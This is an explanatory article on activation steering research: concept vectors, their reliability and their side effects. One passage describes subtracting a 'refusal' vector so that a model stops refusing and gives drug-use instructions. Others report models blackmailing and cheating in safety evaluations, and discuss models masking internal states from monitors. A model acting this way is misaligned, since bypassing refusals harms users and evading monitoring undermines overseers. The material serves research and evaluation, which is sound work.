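The model can still use the earlier emotional context. In another test, a user says that their marriage has been going either "really good" or "really hard" lately, then describes the same anniversary party. In the later layers, the "happy" vector stayed higher in the good version, even though the words about the party were identical. Attention gives the model access to earlier positions, so it can do this without a mood that persists in its activations, and the researchers found no evidence of such a mood.

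Anthropic calls what it found in Claude "functional emotions". The Decoder's *Anthropic discovers "functional emotions" in Claude that influence its behavior* reports that the phrase drew accusations of anthropomorphism on social media. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) argues more specifically that the vectors change the model's output without the wider reorganisation of attention, decision speed and motivation that defines emotion in animals. This seems a fair objection to the word "emotion", but the vectors' effects on blackmail and cheating are the same whatever they are called.

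It would matter more if the effects turned out to be peculiar to one model. *Gemotions*, an informal replication on Google's Gemma4-31B, followed the same method with stories from another model and tested each condition 100 times:

| Steering | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| Add "calm" | 82% |
| None | 86% |
| Add "desperate" | 89% |
| Subtract "calm" | 91% |

The order fits the Claude results, but it is weaker evidence that the vectors cause the change than the replication suggests. With 100 runs per condition, chance alone would produce a gap of 9 points or more between two conditions about 6% of the time, and the other gaps are smaller. The high starting rate also left little room for an increase. On this model, the scenario text alone produced more blackmail than steering with "desperate" produced in Claude, which shows that a prompt can have a large effect.

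### Steering hundreds of concepts

To find out how many behaviours one can steer, Daniel Beaglehole, Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested 512 concepts in a paper in *Science* in February 2026. The concepts fell into five classes: fears, moods, experts, personas (such as Ada Lovelace) and fondness for particular places. For each concept, they trained a predictor called a Recursive Feature Machine (RFM) on the model's activations. For "conspiracy theorist", they used 100 prompts related to conspiracies and 100 unrelated ones, according to MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models*.

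Like a linear probe, an RFM learns to predict from an activation whether the concept is present. Unlike a probe, it can learn curved relationships, so it has no single set of weights to use as a steering vector. The researchers get one from the predictor's gradients. If f is the predictor and h_i the activation for example i, the gradient g_i lists how much f would change with a small change in each entry of h_i. The RFM combines the gradients into a matrix:

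M = (1/n) · (g₁g₁ᵀ + … + gₙgₙᵀ)

The method uses M to give more weight to the directions that mattered, trains f again, and repeats. The steering vector is the top eigenvector of the final M, the direction along which f is most sensitive on average.

Suppose two examples have gradients (2, 1, 0) and (2, −1, 0). M then has 4, 1 and 0 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its top eigenvector is (1, 0, 0). If f were linear, all the gradients would be the same and the method would return the probe's direction. As with principal component analysis, labelled examples are still needed to set the sign, because reversing a gradient leaves M unchanged.

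The process took less than a minute on one graphics processor and needed fewer than 500 training examples per concept, according to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements*. The researchers used open models, including versions of Llama and DeepSeek, and couldn't test closed ones such as Claude. Their method adds a separate vector at nearly every layer, so the signal is larger than a single steering vector, but one strength setting can still control all of it.

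Steering of this kind can override the prompt. When the researchers steered a Llama model towards Isaac Newton and asked it about the accomplishments of Cam Newton, an American football player, it wrongly described Cam Newton as an English mathematician born in 1646.

Steering can also be gradual. In another experiment, the researchers learned a direction from product reviews with ratings of 1 to 5, then had the model review 100 average items at different steering strengths. As the strength changed, the ratings passed through moderately negative and moderately positive values as well as the extremes. A user could also prompt for a mildly negative review, but a number is easier to adjust in small steps than wording.

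The choice of steering method mattered much more for some tasks than for others. The researchers steered two models to translate Python programs into JavaScript, and GPT-4o rated the results. Recursive feature machines (RFMs) did best, while vectors from principal component analysis produced no valid translations. All the methods worked about equally well for translation between human languages.

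### How much depends on the recipe

The *Science* paper reports that newer and larger models were more steerable. The later paper *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan, 2026) used the same 512 concepts but extracted the vectors differently. Small changes to the method had very large effects, which makes the earlier result harder to interpret.

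Their prompts ask for an opinion on a general statement, such as "Life is what you make of it". Half begin with an instruction that activates the concept, for example "Personify someone who is afraid of marriage." Every prompt ends with the same four tokens, which show where the model's reply begins: a marker that opens a label, the word "assistant", a marker that closes the label, and a line break. The table shows the percentage of concepts the researchers could steer in Llama 3.1 8B when they took the activation from each of these four tokens.

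| Token used | Fears | Places | Personas | Experts | Moods | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening marker | 74.5 | 76.7 | 46.4 | 36.3 | 72.5 | 61.3 |
| "assistant" | 9.3 | 6.7 | 24.7 | 13.5 | 78.8 | 26.6 |
| Closing marker | 10.3 | 20.0 | 62.5 | 54.7 | 99.0 | 49.3 |
| Line break | 12.1 | 23.3 | 33.4 | 33.9 | 96.9 | 39.9 |
| Chosen by attention | 72.7 | 77.9 | 62.7 | 78.6 | 99.0 | 78.2 |

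The *Science* paper used the closing marker. With that choice, almost every mood is steerable, but only about 10% of fears are. Moving two tokens earlier raises the share of steerable fears to about 75%, so the low figure at the closing marker doesn't mean the model has no usable direction for fears.

For the last row, Davarmanesh and colleagues choose the token separately for each layer, picking the one that attends most to the instruction at the start, because they expect it to carry more of the concept. They use the same measure to improve the training labels. Normally the predictor learns to output 1 for every prompt with the instruction and 0 for every prompt without it. But an instruction to act as someone who is afraid of snakes has more effect on the answer to "What is your greatest fear?" than to "What color is the sky?", so they replace the 1 with the token's attention to the instruction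 in that prompt. With this and the choice of layers, they could steer about 95% of the concepts.

So the share of steerable concepts nearly doubled without any change to the model. The comparison between models has the same weakness. If a fixed token position suits one model better than another, the first model could appear more steerable only because the steering method suits it better.

The scoring also inflates the 95% figure by keeping the best output across the strengths tried. AxBench, the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, avoids this by testing on separate instructions, so the two sets of numbers aren't comparable. A prompt can also already bring out most of these concepts. To make the vector for fear of marriage, the researchers had to ask the model to personify someone with that fear, so an ordinary user could presumably have made the same request without using a vector.

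Refusal is different because it's easy to ask a model to refuse, but no equally simple request reliably makes it stop. Steering can get around this. The researchers compute a vector from prompts with the instruction "Refuse to answer the following question because it is actually malicious", then subtract it to stop the model from refusing. UC San Diego describes a model that gave instructions for using cocaine after the *Science* team reduced refusal in this way.

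### Steering during training

Steering can also change what a model learns. In 2025, Runjin Chen and co-workers introduced persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits such as sycophancy or a tendency to make things up. To keep a model from picking up an unwanted trait from its fine-tuning data, they added the vector for that trait throughout training and removed it afterwards.

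Adding an unwanted trait's vector during training can limit how much of the trait the model learns. Suppose fitting the training examples requires a value of 4 along the trait's direction and the model starts at 1. Ordinary training would change the weights until they supplied the missing 3. If the added vector already supplies it, training changes the weights little in that direction, and the model returns to about 1 when the vector is removed. Chen and co-workers found that this method limited the unwanted trait and harmed the model's general abilities less than subtracting the vector after training.

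### Tests on equal terms

AxBench is the most useful comparison because it scores prompting, fine-tuning and steering on the same concepts and instructions. For fine-tuning, Wu and colleagues included full fine-tuning, LoRA and LoReFT, a lightweight method that trains changes to the activations. Prompting did best on average, with the fine-tuning methods slightly behind. ReFT-r1, the researchers' own method, was the only steering method that came close.

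In AxBench, ReFT-r1 was competitive with prompting on Gemma-2-2B but well behind on the larger Gemma-2-9B, where prompting scores were much higher. Larger models may be more steerable, but they are also better at following written instructions, and prompting gained more from the larger size than ReFT-r1 did.

Increasing the steering strength didn't solve the problem. In earlier layers, the concept became more prominent in the answers up to a point and then less so. In later layers, it kept becoming more prominent, but the model followed the user's instructions less well. For example, if stronger steering raises the concept rating from 1 to 2 but lowers the instruction rating from 2 to 1, with fluency steady at 2, AxBench's score stays at 1.5.

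Later work has changed how steering methods rank against each other more than how they rank against prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen's carefully selected sparse autoencoder features, for instance, performed almost as well as LoRA but still worse than prompting. *Mind the coherence gap* compares Autosteer, a feature-steering method from the company Goodfire, with simple prompting, an agentic method and a combined approach. It tests them on Llama 8B and 70B, using ten goals with 30 prompts each. A language model judged how strongly the behaviour appeared and how much coherence the text lost. The paper concludes that prompting is the cheapest and most reliable option, and that feature steering needs better feature selection and edits that damage coherence less.

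These tests mostly use requests that the model will comply with, which favours prompting. They also report averages, though a steering vector's effect can vary a lot between inputs. Still, there seems to be little reason to start with steering for a concept that one can describe in a sentence, because a prompt needs no access to the model's activations and no search for the right layer.

### Steering and fine-tuning as weight updates

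Fine-tuning may do better than a fixed vector partly because its effect can depend on the input. We can write both methods as changes to a layer that turns an input x into Wx + b, where W is a matrix of weights and b is a bias. The table shows what each method does to this layer and how many numbers it sets if the layer has 1,600 inputs and 1,600 outputs.

| Method | Output of the layer | Numbers to set |
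|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | Wx + (b + αv) | 1,600 |
| LoRA with rank 8 | (W + sBA)x + b | 25,600 |
| Full fine-tuning of W | (W + ΔW)x + b | 2,560,000 |

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the weight matrix W as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, multiplied by a scale s. With rank 8, B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows. A steering vector changes only the bias, so Li and colleagues could store theirs in the model permanently. We can therefore treat all three as weight updates that a control signal switches on, with α or s setting the strength.

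With rank 1, B is a single vector u and A is a single row a, so LoRA adds s(a·x)u. This is a steering vector whose strength depends on the input, whereas a fixed steering vector adds the same vector for every input. Suppose u = (1, 1, 0), a = (0, 0, 1) and s = 1. For x = (1, 0, 2), a·x is 2, so LoRA adds (2, 2, 0). For x = (1, 0, 0), a·x is 0, so it adds nothing.

A LoRA adapter can thus learn when to act as well as what to do, while ordinary steering needs a separate rule for when to act, such as the condition vector in conditional steering. The adapter has more parameters to fit, however, and needs a training run. A model also uses the same weights at every token position, so no fixed change to the weights can exactly reproduce a vector added only after the user's prompt. To do that, the weight update has to vary while the model runs.

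### Where people use steering

In May 2024, Anthropic let the public talk for 24 hours to Golden Gate Claude, a version of its model that it had steered to keep bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. The developer dlouapre, who knew of no public reproduction, later tried to get a Llama model to keep bringing up the Eiffel Tower and found this harder than expected.

Since then, the clearest practical case for steering has been in testing models. Anthropic's blackmail and cheating experiments, for instance, belong to evaluations it uses for its production models, and it ran the blackmail experiment on an unreleased snapshot. In such an evaluation, developers can see that the "desperate" vector becomes active before the model resorts to blackmail, but that alone doesn't show that one leads to the other. Steering lets them test this by changing the vector without changing the scenario's text. Prompting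 is less precise, because telling the model that it feels desperate also changes the text it reads and might make it suspect a test.

Anthropic also proposes monitoring models by measuring these vectors without adding anything to the activations. A spike in "desperate" or "panic" during training or use could prompt a closer look at what the model is writing. Because desperation can arise in many situations, this might catch problems that a list of specific bad behaviours would miss. It would be especially useful in cases like the methodical cheating, where the text contains no warning signs. Anthropic warns against training models to hide signs of states like desperation, since a model might learn to mask the underlying representations while still having them.

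## When does steering fail, and can failure be predicted?

A steering vector that works on average can still have no effect on many inputs, or the opposite of the intended effect. In the standard multiple-choice tests, steering shifts the model away from the intended behaviour on about a third of inputs. The activations used to make a vector are a fairly good guide to which behaviours will be hard to steer, but nobody can reliably predict the vector's effect on a single input.

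### Failures behind the average

The first systematic evidence came from Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They took the difference-of-means method of Panickssery and colleagues, which until then had mostly been judged by average effects, and applied it to 40 sets of multiple-choice questions on two chat models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. For each question, they compared the model's logits, the scores it gives to possible next tokens before turning them into probabilities:

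m = logit(answer with the behaviour) − logit(answer without it)

They computed m at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, fitted a straight line and used its slope to measure steerability. If m is 1, 2 and 3 at strengths of −1, 0 and 1, the slope is 1. If m is 3, 2 and 1, the slope is −1, and they call the input anti-steerable because adding the vector makes the behaviour less likely. Three inputs with slopes of 3, 1 and −1 have the same average as three inputs with slopes of 1, so the average doesn't measure how reliable a vector is.

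Every behaviour had some anti-steerable inputs, and in several sets they made up almost half. For some behaviours, the median input hardly responded to steering. In other sets the inputs fell into two clusters, one of which was sometimes anti-steerable.

The answer format explains part of this variation. Tan and colleagues balanced their training data so that A and B (and, where used, Yes and No) marked the desired answer equally often. But the vector for one kind of corrigibility still worked better when the desired answer was B, and a vector for self-awareness worked better when it was A. Balanced data evidently doesn't make the model equally easy to steer towards both letters. In many datasets, though, most of the variation was unrelated to the format.

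The researchers also added instructions to the test prompts that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Most vectors that had worked before still worked, though usually less well, especially in Qwen. They carried over best when the unsteered model behaved similarly in the old and new settings. This is a problem because people often want steering to produce behaviour that a model doesn't already show.

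Perhaps the training texts didn't bring out the behaviour clearly enough. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, using Llama 2 7B and 36 of the same sets of questions. Their training prompts contained one or more of three elements: an answer already filled in, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples. This gives seven prompt types, because a prompt with none of the three creates no contrast.

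All seven types produced vectors that worked on average, and none was clearly best. Depending on the type, 29% to 43% of test inputs moved the wrong way. This share varied much more between sets of questions, from 3% to 50%.

A vector with no consistent effect would lower m on about half of all inputs by chance, so a figure of 50% means that steering has failed, not that it has reversed the behaviour overall. The percentages also include inputs where steering has only a small effect. If m falls from 5 to 4, for example, the chance of choosing the desired answer over the other one falls only from 99.3% to 98.2%. So although m fell on a third of inputs, far fewer than a third of answers may have changed for the worse.

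### Predicting failure from the activations

Joschka Braun, the study's first author, looked for the cause in his master's thesis. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, starts from the differences between paired activations that are averaged to make the vector. If these point in similar directions, their average should represent each of them well. He measures this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones:

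cos(d, v) = d·v / (|d| |v|)

Here |d| is the length of d. Directional agreement is the mean of this cosine over all the pair differences, where v is the steering vector. In the earlier three-number example, the pair differences are (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the steering vector is (1, 1, 0). The first cosine is 3 / (2.24 × 1.41) = 0.95 and the second is 1 / (1 × 1.41) = 0.71, so the directional agreement is 0.83.

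Averaging differences that point in different directions also cancels part of them, which leaves a short steering vector. In the example, the differences have an average length of 1.62, or 1.14 times the length of the steering vector. This ratio was around 2 for the most steerable behaviours in Llama 2 7B and above 4 for the least steerable.

The thesis also measures how well the steering direction separates the two kinds of example. One projects every activation onto the steering vector and computes

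d′ = |difference between the two means| / √(average of the two variances)

In the example, the activations with the property had dot products of 4 and 4 with the steering vector, and those without it had dot products of 1 and 3. The means are 4 and 2 and the variances are 0 and 1, so d′ = 2 / √0.5 = 2.83. A low d′ means that the two groups overlap along the direction in which steering moves them.

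Across the 36 sets, higher directional agreement and higher d′ were both associated with larger average effects and fewer anti-steerable inputs. For most sets, a vector made from 150 pairs already had a cosine above 0.95 with the vector made from 500, so too little data doesn't seem to be the main problem. An unreliable vector can therefore be a stable average of differences that point in inconsistent directions.

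Greater agreement between the pair differences doesn't necessarily produce a better vector, though. Adding instructions to the training prompts made the differences agree much more closely, but the resulting vectors steered no better. This is probably because every pair then contains the same contrast between two instructions, which makes the differences similar even if the behaviour has no consistent direction. Directional agreement seems useful for comparing behaviours when the vectors are built the same way, but less useful for comparing ways of building them.

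These results came from a single 2023 model. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the analysis to six newer Qwen, Gemma and Llama models and 38 sets of questions on personality, truthfulness and safety. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = |v|² / (total variance with the behaviour + total variance without it)

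In the example, |v|² is 2 and the total variances are 2 and 1, so the ratio is 0.67. Unlike d′, the ratio counts variation in every direction. The two examples with the property differ only at right angles to the steering vector, so d′ ignores the difference between them.

The researchers computed each measure for every combination of question set and layer, then correlated it with steerability. The table also shows two weaker predictors, manifold capacity and intrinsic dimension. Manifold capacity reflects how few dimensions are enough to keep the two groups of activations separable, and intrinsic dimension estimates how many dimensions the pair differences occupy.

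| Measure | Correlation in each of six models | All models, adjusted for question set | All models, adjusted for layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Directional agreement | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Manifold capacity | 0.47 to 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.16 to 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

With all models pooled, the signal-to-noise ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability, so it accounts for about 58% of the variation. Developers can compute the ratio before steering anything. The correlation also holds after adjusting for the question set, which suggests that the ratio can help with choosing a layer. But steerability here is an average over test inputs, so a high ratio means that a vector will probably work overall, but developers can't use it to predict which inputs will go wrong.

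To find out why separation matters, Bhattarai and Alhanai built artificial activations by combining a known behaviour direction with randomly selected other directions. The signal-to-noise ratio closely tracked how well the difference of means recovered the true direction, with a rank correlation of 0.91. It was only weakly related to the number of other directions (−0.33) and unrelated to how much the directions overlapped. This fits the idea that steering fails when averaging misses the true direction. However, the simulation assumes that a true direction exists, which may not hold for some behaviours.

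### A rival explanation for differences between inputs

A steering vector that points the right way on average might still work better for some inputs than for others. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of this variation comes from the geometry around each input and would remain even with better vectors.

The ideal steering vector for a particular input, called the central axis, is the difference r_c − r, where r is the input's activation without steering and r_c is an activation that would produce fluent text expressing the concept. An ordinary steering vector is an average over other inputs, so it has one part along this axis and another at right angles to it.

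Suppose an input needs a change of (0, 1, 0) and someone adds the steering vector (1, 1, 0). The input gets the change it needs plus an extra (1, 0, 0). According to Gao and colleagues, both the size of the extra part and its direction around the axis matter. If the extra part contains more of the target concept than of competing concepts, the concept appears sooner. Otherwise it appears later or not at all. Two vectors at the same angle to the axis can therefore have opposite results. The hypothesis is named for this picture of an axis with better and worse directions around it.

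They also argue that knowing the axis and the steering vector isn't enough to tell which directions are good. If a model stores more concepts than its activations have dimensions, different mixtures of concepts can add up to the same difference. In two dimensions, with three concepts along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), a difference of (1, 1) could come from equal parts of the first two concepts or from the third alone. The extra part of a steering vector could help in one case and hurt in the other.

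Gao and colleagues tested the hypothesis on 100 concepts with a small Gemma model and Llama 2 7B. In one experiment, they gradually removed the part of the steering vector perpendicular to each input's axis. When they kept more of it, the concept appeared at a lower steering strength, and the text also broke down at a lower strength. This matches their prediction, but a simpler explanation is that an axis estimated from a single input is noisy, so some of what they removed may have been part of the concept's direction.

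Another test compared pairs of inputs for the same concept. If the axis determined how an input responds, inputs with similar axes should need similar steering strengths before the concept appears. The correlation between similarity of axes and similarity of required strengths was −0.034, effectively zero. The hypothesis predicts this result, but noisy measurements of when a concept first appears would also produce it. Information about an input other than its axis might still predict its response.

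The case for the cylinder itself is still fairly weak, but it is hard to dispute the more general point that a single fixed vector can't be the ideal change for every input. That point is compatible with the results on separation, which explain why steering is more reliable for some behaviours than others. The cylindrical hypothesis is meant to explain the failures that remain within one behaviour.

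### How tests can mislead

Steering methods are often tested on too few models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, whereas the original studies had used only a handful. Many models showed no improvement, and some got worse.

Not all three methods use steering vectors in the narrow sense. DoLa adds no vector and instead chooses each word by comparing the predictions of later and earlier layers. Function vectors are closer, because they are added to a model's activations to make it perform a task such as translation. Task vectors also carry over a task from worked examples, but usually by replacing an activation rather than adding to it. The study is still a good reason to distrust results from only a few models, but it provides only indirect evidence about difference-of-means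 vectors.

Another weakness is the lack of a proper control, since a random vector might have changed the model's answers as well. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) compared an anti-sycophancy vector for Qwen3-14B with 960 control vectors on 128 questions. Vectors of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts, so the researchers scaled each one to change the model's predictions on unrelated prompts by about the same amount. The anti-sycophancy vector changed the difference between logits by 4.23 on average.

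| Control vectors (320 of each) | Effect exceeded by the top 5% | Controls that beat the real vector | Cosine of at least 0.5 with the real vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 2.35 | 0 | 0% |
| Random mixtures of the activations' eight main directions | 3.84 | 0 | 7.8% |
| Same pair differences with signs flipped at random | 4.12 | 4 | 25.3% |

The random directions had an average effect of 1.12, about a quarter of the real vector's. A study without controls would have attributed that part of the effect to the concept, although almost any disturbance produces it. The real vector clearly beat the random directions, but it did not beat the third group by the strict standard the researchers had set in advance.

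The third comparison is less damaging than it looks, because many of its controls are weaker copies of the vector they are supposed to test. For example, the pair differences (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0) average to a steering vector of (1, 1, 0). Flipping the sign of the second difference before averaging gives (1, 0, 0), which still has a cosine of 0.71 with the original. All four controls that beat the steering vector had cosines above 0.80 with it. Luo and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how closely the controls resemble the real vector.

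Their data also show that a vector doesn't have to be precise to produce most of the average effect. Controls with a cosine of about 0.3 to the real vector had 73% of its effect, and those with a cosine of about 0.5 had 85%. Direction does matter, since reversing the real vector gave −3.90. But a large effect, even one well above that of random vectors, doesn't show that a vector is the model's own direction for a concept. Nor does it show that the vector is reliable, since at least seven of the 128 questions moved the wrong way by 1.5 or more.

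A vector can also improve a test score without producing the intended behavior. An anti-sycophancy vector should make a model correct users who are wrong without making it contradict users who are right. Luo and colleagues tested this with 64 facts, two models and two ways of scoring the answers. Steering improved the score in all four combinations when the user was wrong, so all four would have looked successful if the test had included only mistaken users. But in three of them, steering also lowered the score when the user was right, as if the vector had made the model more contrary.

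Multiple-choice scores may not predict what a model will write. In the test with the 64 facts, the only good result was for Qwen's multiple-choice answers, and DeepSeek-V2-Lite failed on both scores. But when three people rated short free-text answers, steering helped DeepSeek more than Qwen. With steering, DeepSeek stated the correct fact to mistaken users 17 percentage points more often, and did no worse with users who were right. Qwen's gain was under 2 points and could easily have been chance. The answers were cut off at 64 tokens, so these ratings are weak evidence about longer text.

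Using a language model to rate free text is cheaper, but the automatic judge in this study agreed too poorly with the human raters to be usable. It scored 0.56, where 1 is perfect and the required minimum was 0.80. Other judges may well do better, but it's important to check them against human raters because AxBench and the tests of the cylindrical hypothesis also rely on automatic judges.

SteerCheck's standards are strict, but some vectors meet them. Vectors for continuing English text in French beat all three kinds of control in both Qwen and DeepSeek, although even a small violation of the statistical assumptions could overturn these results. Most of the detailed results concern one behaviour, so they are better evidence of what can go wrong in an evaluation than of how often it does.

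### How much can better vectors fix?

Many of these failures may come from poor vectors and settings. Braun and colleagues used one layer for all 36 behaviours and mostly a single strength, which can't have been the best choice for each behaviour. There is good evidence for this explanation at the level of whole behaviours. By changing how they extracted the vectors, Davarmanesh and colleagues nearly doubled the share of concepts they could steer, and Jørgensen and Hansen made sparse autoencoder features much more competitive by selecting them carefully. The link between signal-to-noise ratio and steerability across layers also suggests that better choices would improve steering.

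It's less clear that tuning prevents failures on individual inputs. The figure from Davarmanesh and colleagues counts a concept as steerable based on its best output, so steering toward it could still fail on many of a user's inputs.

The seven prompt types test the reply more directly, and the results mostly count against it. The prompt types produced very different vectors for the same behaviour, with cosine similarities as low as 0.07, yet behaviours that were hard to steer with one type tended to be hard to steer with the others. Braun concludes that steering fails mainly because of how the model represents the behaviour, and that better training data probably can't fix this. But all seven types used a difference of means at the same layer, so a different method could still work better.

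Braun also found that the prompt types overlapped in which behaviours were hard to steer, but much less in which individual inputs failed. For some pairs of types, one even tended to succeed on inputs where the other failed. An input that fails with one vector may therefore respond to another. Exploiting this would require a method that chooses or adjusts the vector for each input, and both Braun and Gao and colleagues see more flexible methods of this kind as the way forward. Because such methods must learn more from the same examples, they could also fit the training data well but fail on new inputs.

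## What else changes when one behaviour is steered?

Steering one behaviour usually changes others as well. In a study of 67 behaviours, the average steering vector shifted about 22 to 33 other behaviours, depending on the model, though most shifts were small. More seriously, steering can weaken a model's safety training or make its text incoherent, and common tests can miss both problems. The remedies tried so far reduce side effects but don't eliminate them.

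### Measuring side effects across 67 behaviours

Researchers usually look for side effects after steering, using only a few measures chosen in advance. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) instead measured how steering each behaviour on a fixed list affects all the others. The list includes showing initiative, using analogies and detecting harmful intent. They used the open-weight models Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B.

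For each behaviour, the researchers made a difference-of-means vector and added it at one middle layer, at every token position. They dropped the vectors that didn't reliably change their own target behaviour, which left 52, 52 and 47 vectors for the three models. They still measured all 67 behaviours, because a behaviour without a working vector can change when another is steered.

The results form a table called the cross-effect matrix, with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one. To estimate one entry, such as the effect of steering initiative on giving examples, the researchers took four steps:

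1. They found the widest range of steering strengths, negative to positive, at which the model still wrote normal text.
2. They had the model answer 96 prompts, four times at each of five strengths in that range. The prompts included coding questions, angry complaints and borderline-harmful requests, because a side effect can only show up where a prompt gives it an opportunity.
3. Another model, Gemma-4-31B, rated how far each answer gave examples, on a scale from 1 to 4.
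4. For each prompt, they fitted a straight line to the 20 ratings. The average slope of the 96 lines is the matrix entry.

Suppose the strengths run from −2 to 2 and the ratings for one prompt rise steadily from 2.0 to 2.4. The slope is 0.1. If the ratings for a second prompt don't change, the average slope across the two prompts is 0.05. Vectors have different usable ranges, so the researchers multiply the average slope by the width of the range, here 4, to get a total change of 0.2 points.

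Among the side effects that passed a statistical test, the median was 0.20 to 0.25 points. This is the difference between the most negative and most positive steering strengths, so adding the vector to an unsteered model would produce only about half of it. The largest effects would still be easy to notice. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards clear explanations of policy raised initiative by 1.09 points, and steering towards minimal answers lowered the use of examples by 0.92.

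In 33% to 50% of the tested pairs, steering one behaviour had a statistically significant effect on the other. The number of other behaviours affected varied a lot between vectors. In Gemma-3-4B, steering initiative changed 36, while steering the detection of harmful intent changed only 9. Random vectors moved the ratings by 0.007 points, even at strengths well above the usual ones, but this check covered only six entries of the matrix.

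Many of the side effects fall along a single axis from terse to elaborate, which explains about 64% of the variance in the matrix. Towards the elaborate end, the model gives longer answers, shows more initiative, explains in more depth and gives more support to learners. Length alone accounts for at most 19% of the couplings. In unsteered answers, the main pattern explains only about 9 to 10% of the variance, so these behaviours don't normally rise and fall together as much. Steering seems to push the model along this axis whichever behaviour the vector targets.

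This makes some side effects easy to guess. For example, a vector that makes answers fuller will probably also add more examples. But removing the axis from the data hardly changes roughly half of the significant effects. Safety behaviours are also in quite different places in the Gemma and Qwen models, so the pattern from one family is a poor guide to safety in the other.

### Can side effects be predicted?

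The side effects of steering are often asymmetric, so steering behaviour A may change behaviour B more than steering B changes A. Cosine similarity between the two steering vectors cannot be used to predict this difference, because cos(a, b) = cos(b, a). A high similarity suggests only that steering either behaviour should also increase the other.

Steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Perhaps a thorough answer includes its caveats, while a model steered to admit doubt ends its answer sooner. Among pairs of behaviours where steering each one significantly affected the other, 18 to 26% had effects with opposite signs. A symmetric measure predicts the same effect in both directions, so it must get at least one sign wrong for each of these pairs.

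Ong and colleagues found that, across all pairs, cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best of several refinements reached 23%. A popular safety check, the cosine between a new vector and the refusal vector, did no better. On part of the Gemma-3-4B data, its correlation with the measured effect on refusal was between 0.01 and 0.24. A low cosine with the refusal vector is therefore little evidence that a steering vector is safe.

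Their own method represents the steered behaviour and the affected behaviour differently. The steered behaviour i has its steering vector v_i. The affected behaviour j has a linear probe r_j, trained to predict the judge's rating from activations four or five layers later. A matrix W estimates what the layers in between do to the vector. The prediction is

effect of steering i on j ≈ (Wv_i)·r_j

Two behaviours, A and B, could have steering vectors v_A = (1, 0) and v_B = (0, 1) and probes r_A = (1, −1) and r_B = (1, 1). If the layers between steering and probing change nothing, steering A changes B by v_A·r_B = 1, while steering B changes A by v_B·r_A = −1. The cosine between the steering vectors is 0, so someone relying on it would expect neither effect. The layers in between can also reverse a side effect. If they turned (0, 1) into (2, 1), steering B would raise A by 1 instead of lowering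 it.

The researchers fitted W and the probes to 1,288 to 2,039 unsteered answers per model, whereas each full matrix took about 128,000 answers. They then predicted side effects for behaviours whose measured effects they had held back. Among the 10% of side effects predicted to be largest, the predicted sign was right in 68 to 78% of cases, compared with 50 to 58% for always guessing the more common sign.

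About a quarter of the flagged signs were still wrong, so the method is better for deciding what to test than for replacing the tests. The rank correlation between predicted and measured side effects was only 0.27 to 0.39, when measurement noise alone would have allowed 0.79 to 0.91. Most of the remaining error seems to come from the probes, because using the real change in activations instead of W's estimate helped only a little. The method also predicts the size of a side effect less well than its sign. Knowing which behaviours are easily disturbed identified the largest effects more accurately than the method did.

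All of these results depend on ratings by language models. A second judge from another model family agreed closely with the first on the answers it re-rated (rank correlation 0.93). But when one of the researchers rated 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, agreement reached the required 0.70 on only four. A human reader might therefore notice rather different side effects.

### Side effects on safety

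Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, looked specifically at behaviours that matter for safety. They applied five steering methods to three models, targeting harmful compliance, hallucination or bias, and measured the results on 17 datasets in seven areas. Their measure of side effects, which they call entanglement, is

entanglement = √( (1/n) · [(y₁′ − y₁)² + … + (yₙ′ − yₙ)²] )

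Here y₁ is the model's score on the first dataset before steering and y₁′ is its score afterwards, and so on for the n datasets outside the target area. If four scores change by 3, −4, 0 and 0 points, the entanglement is 2.5. A plain average would be −0.25, because the gain and the loss nearly cancel. The formula treats gains and losses alike, so high entanglement means the scores changed a lot, which isn't always bad.

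Reasoning was the most stable area, with entanglement below 2%. Social behaviours and moral and political judgements changed most. The social behaviours included sycophancy, favouring particular brands, and prolonging conversations unnecessarily, and the worst loss among them was 76%. A developer who checked only reasoning scores would miss most of these changes.

The side effects also depended on the model and the method. When models were steered not to contradict the text they were given, Gemma-2-2B's political answers moved to the left and Llama-3.1-8B's to the right. On Llama, one method of steering against invented facts also reduced contradictions of the given text, while another increased them.

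In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) suggest that checking related behaviours may not be enough either. They ask whether a steered model keeps its general abilities, whether it keeps behaviours closely related to the target, and whether it still keeps those behaviours when the input is misleading. In one experiment, they steered models to trust a supplied document when it contradicted what the models had learned in training. This worked, and the models could still answer from memory when they had no document, but they were more easily misled by irrelevant information in the prompt.

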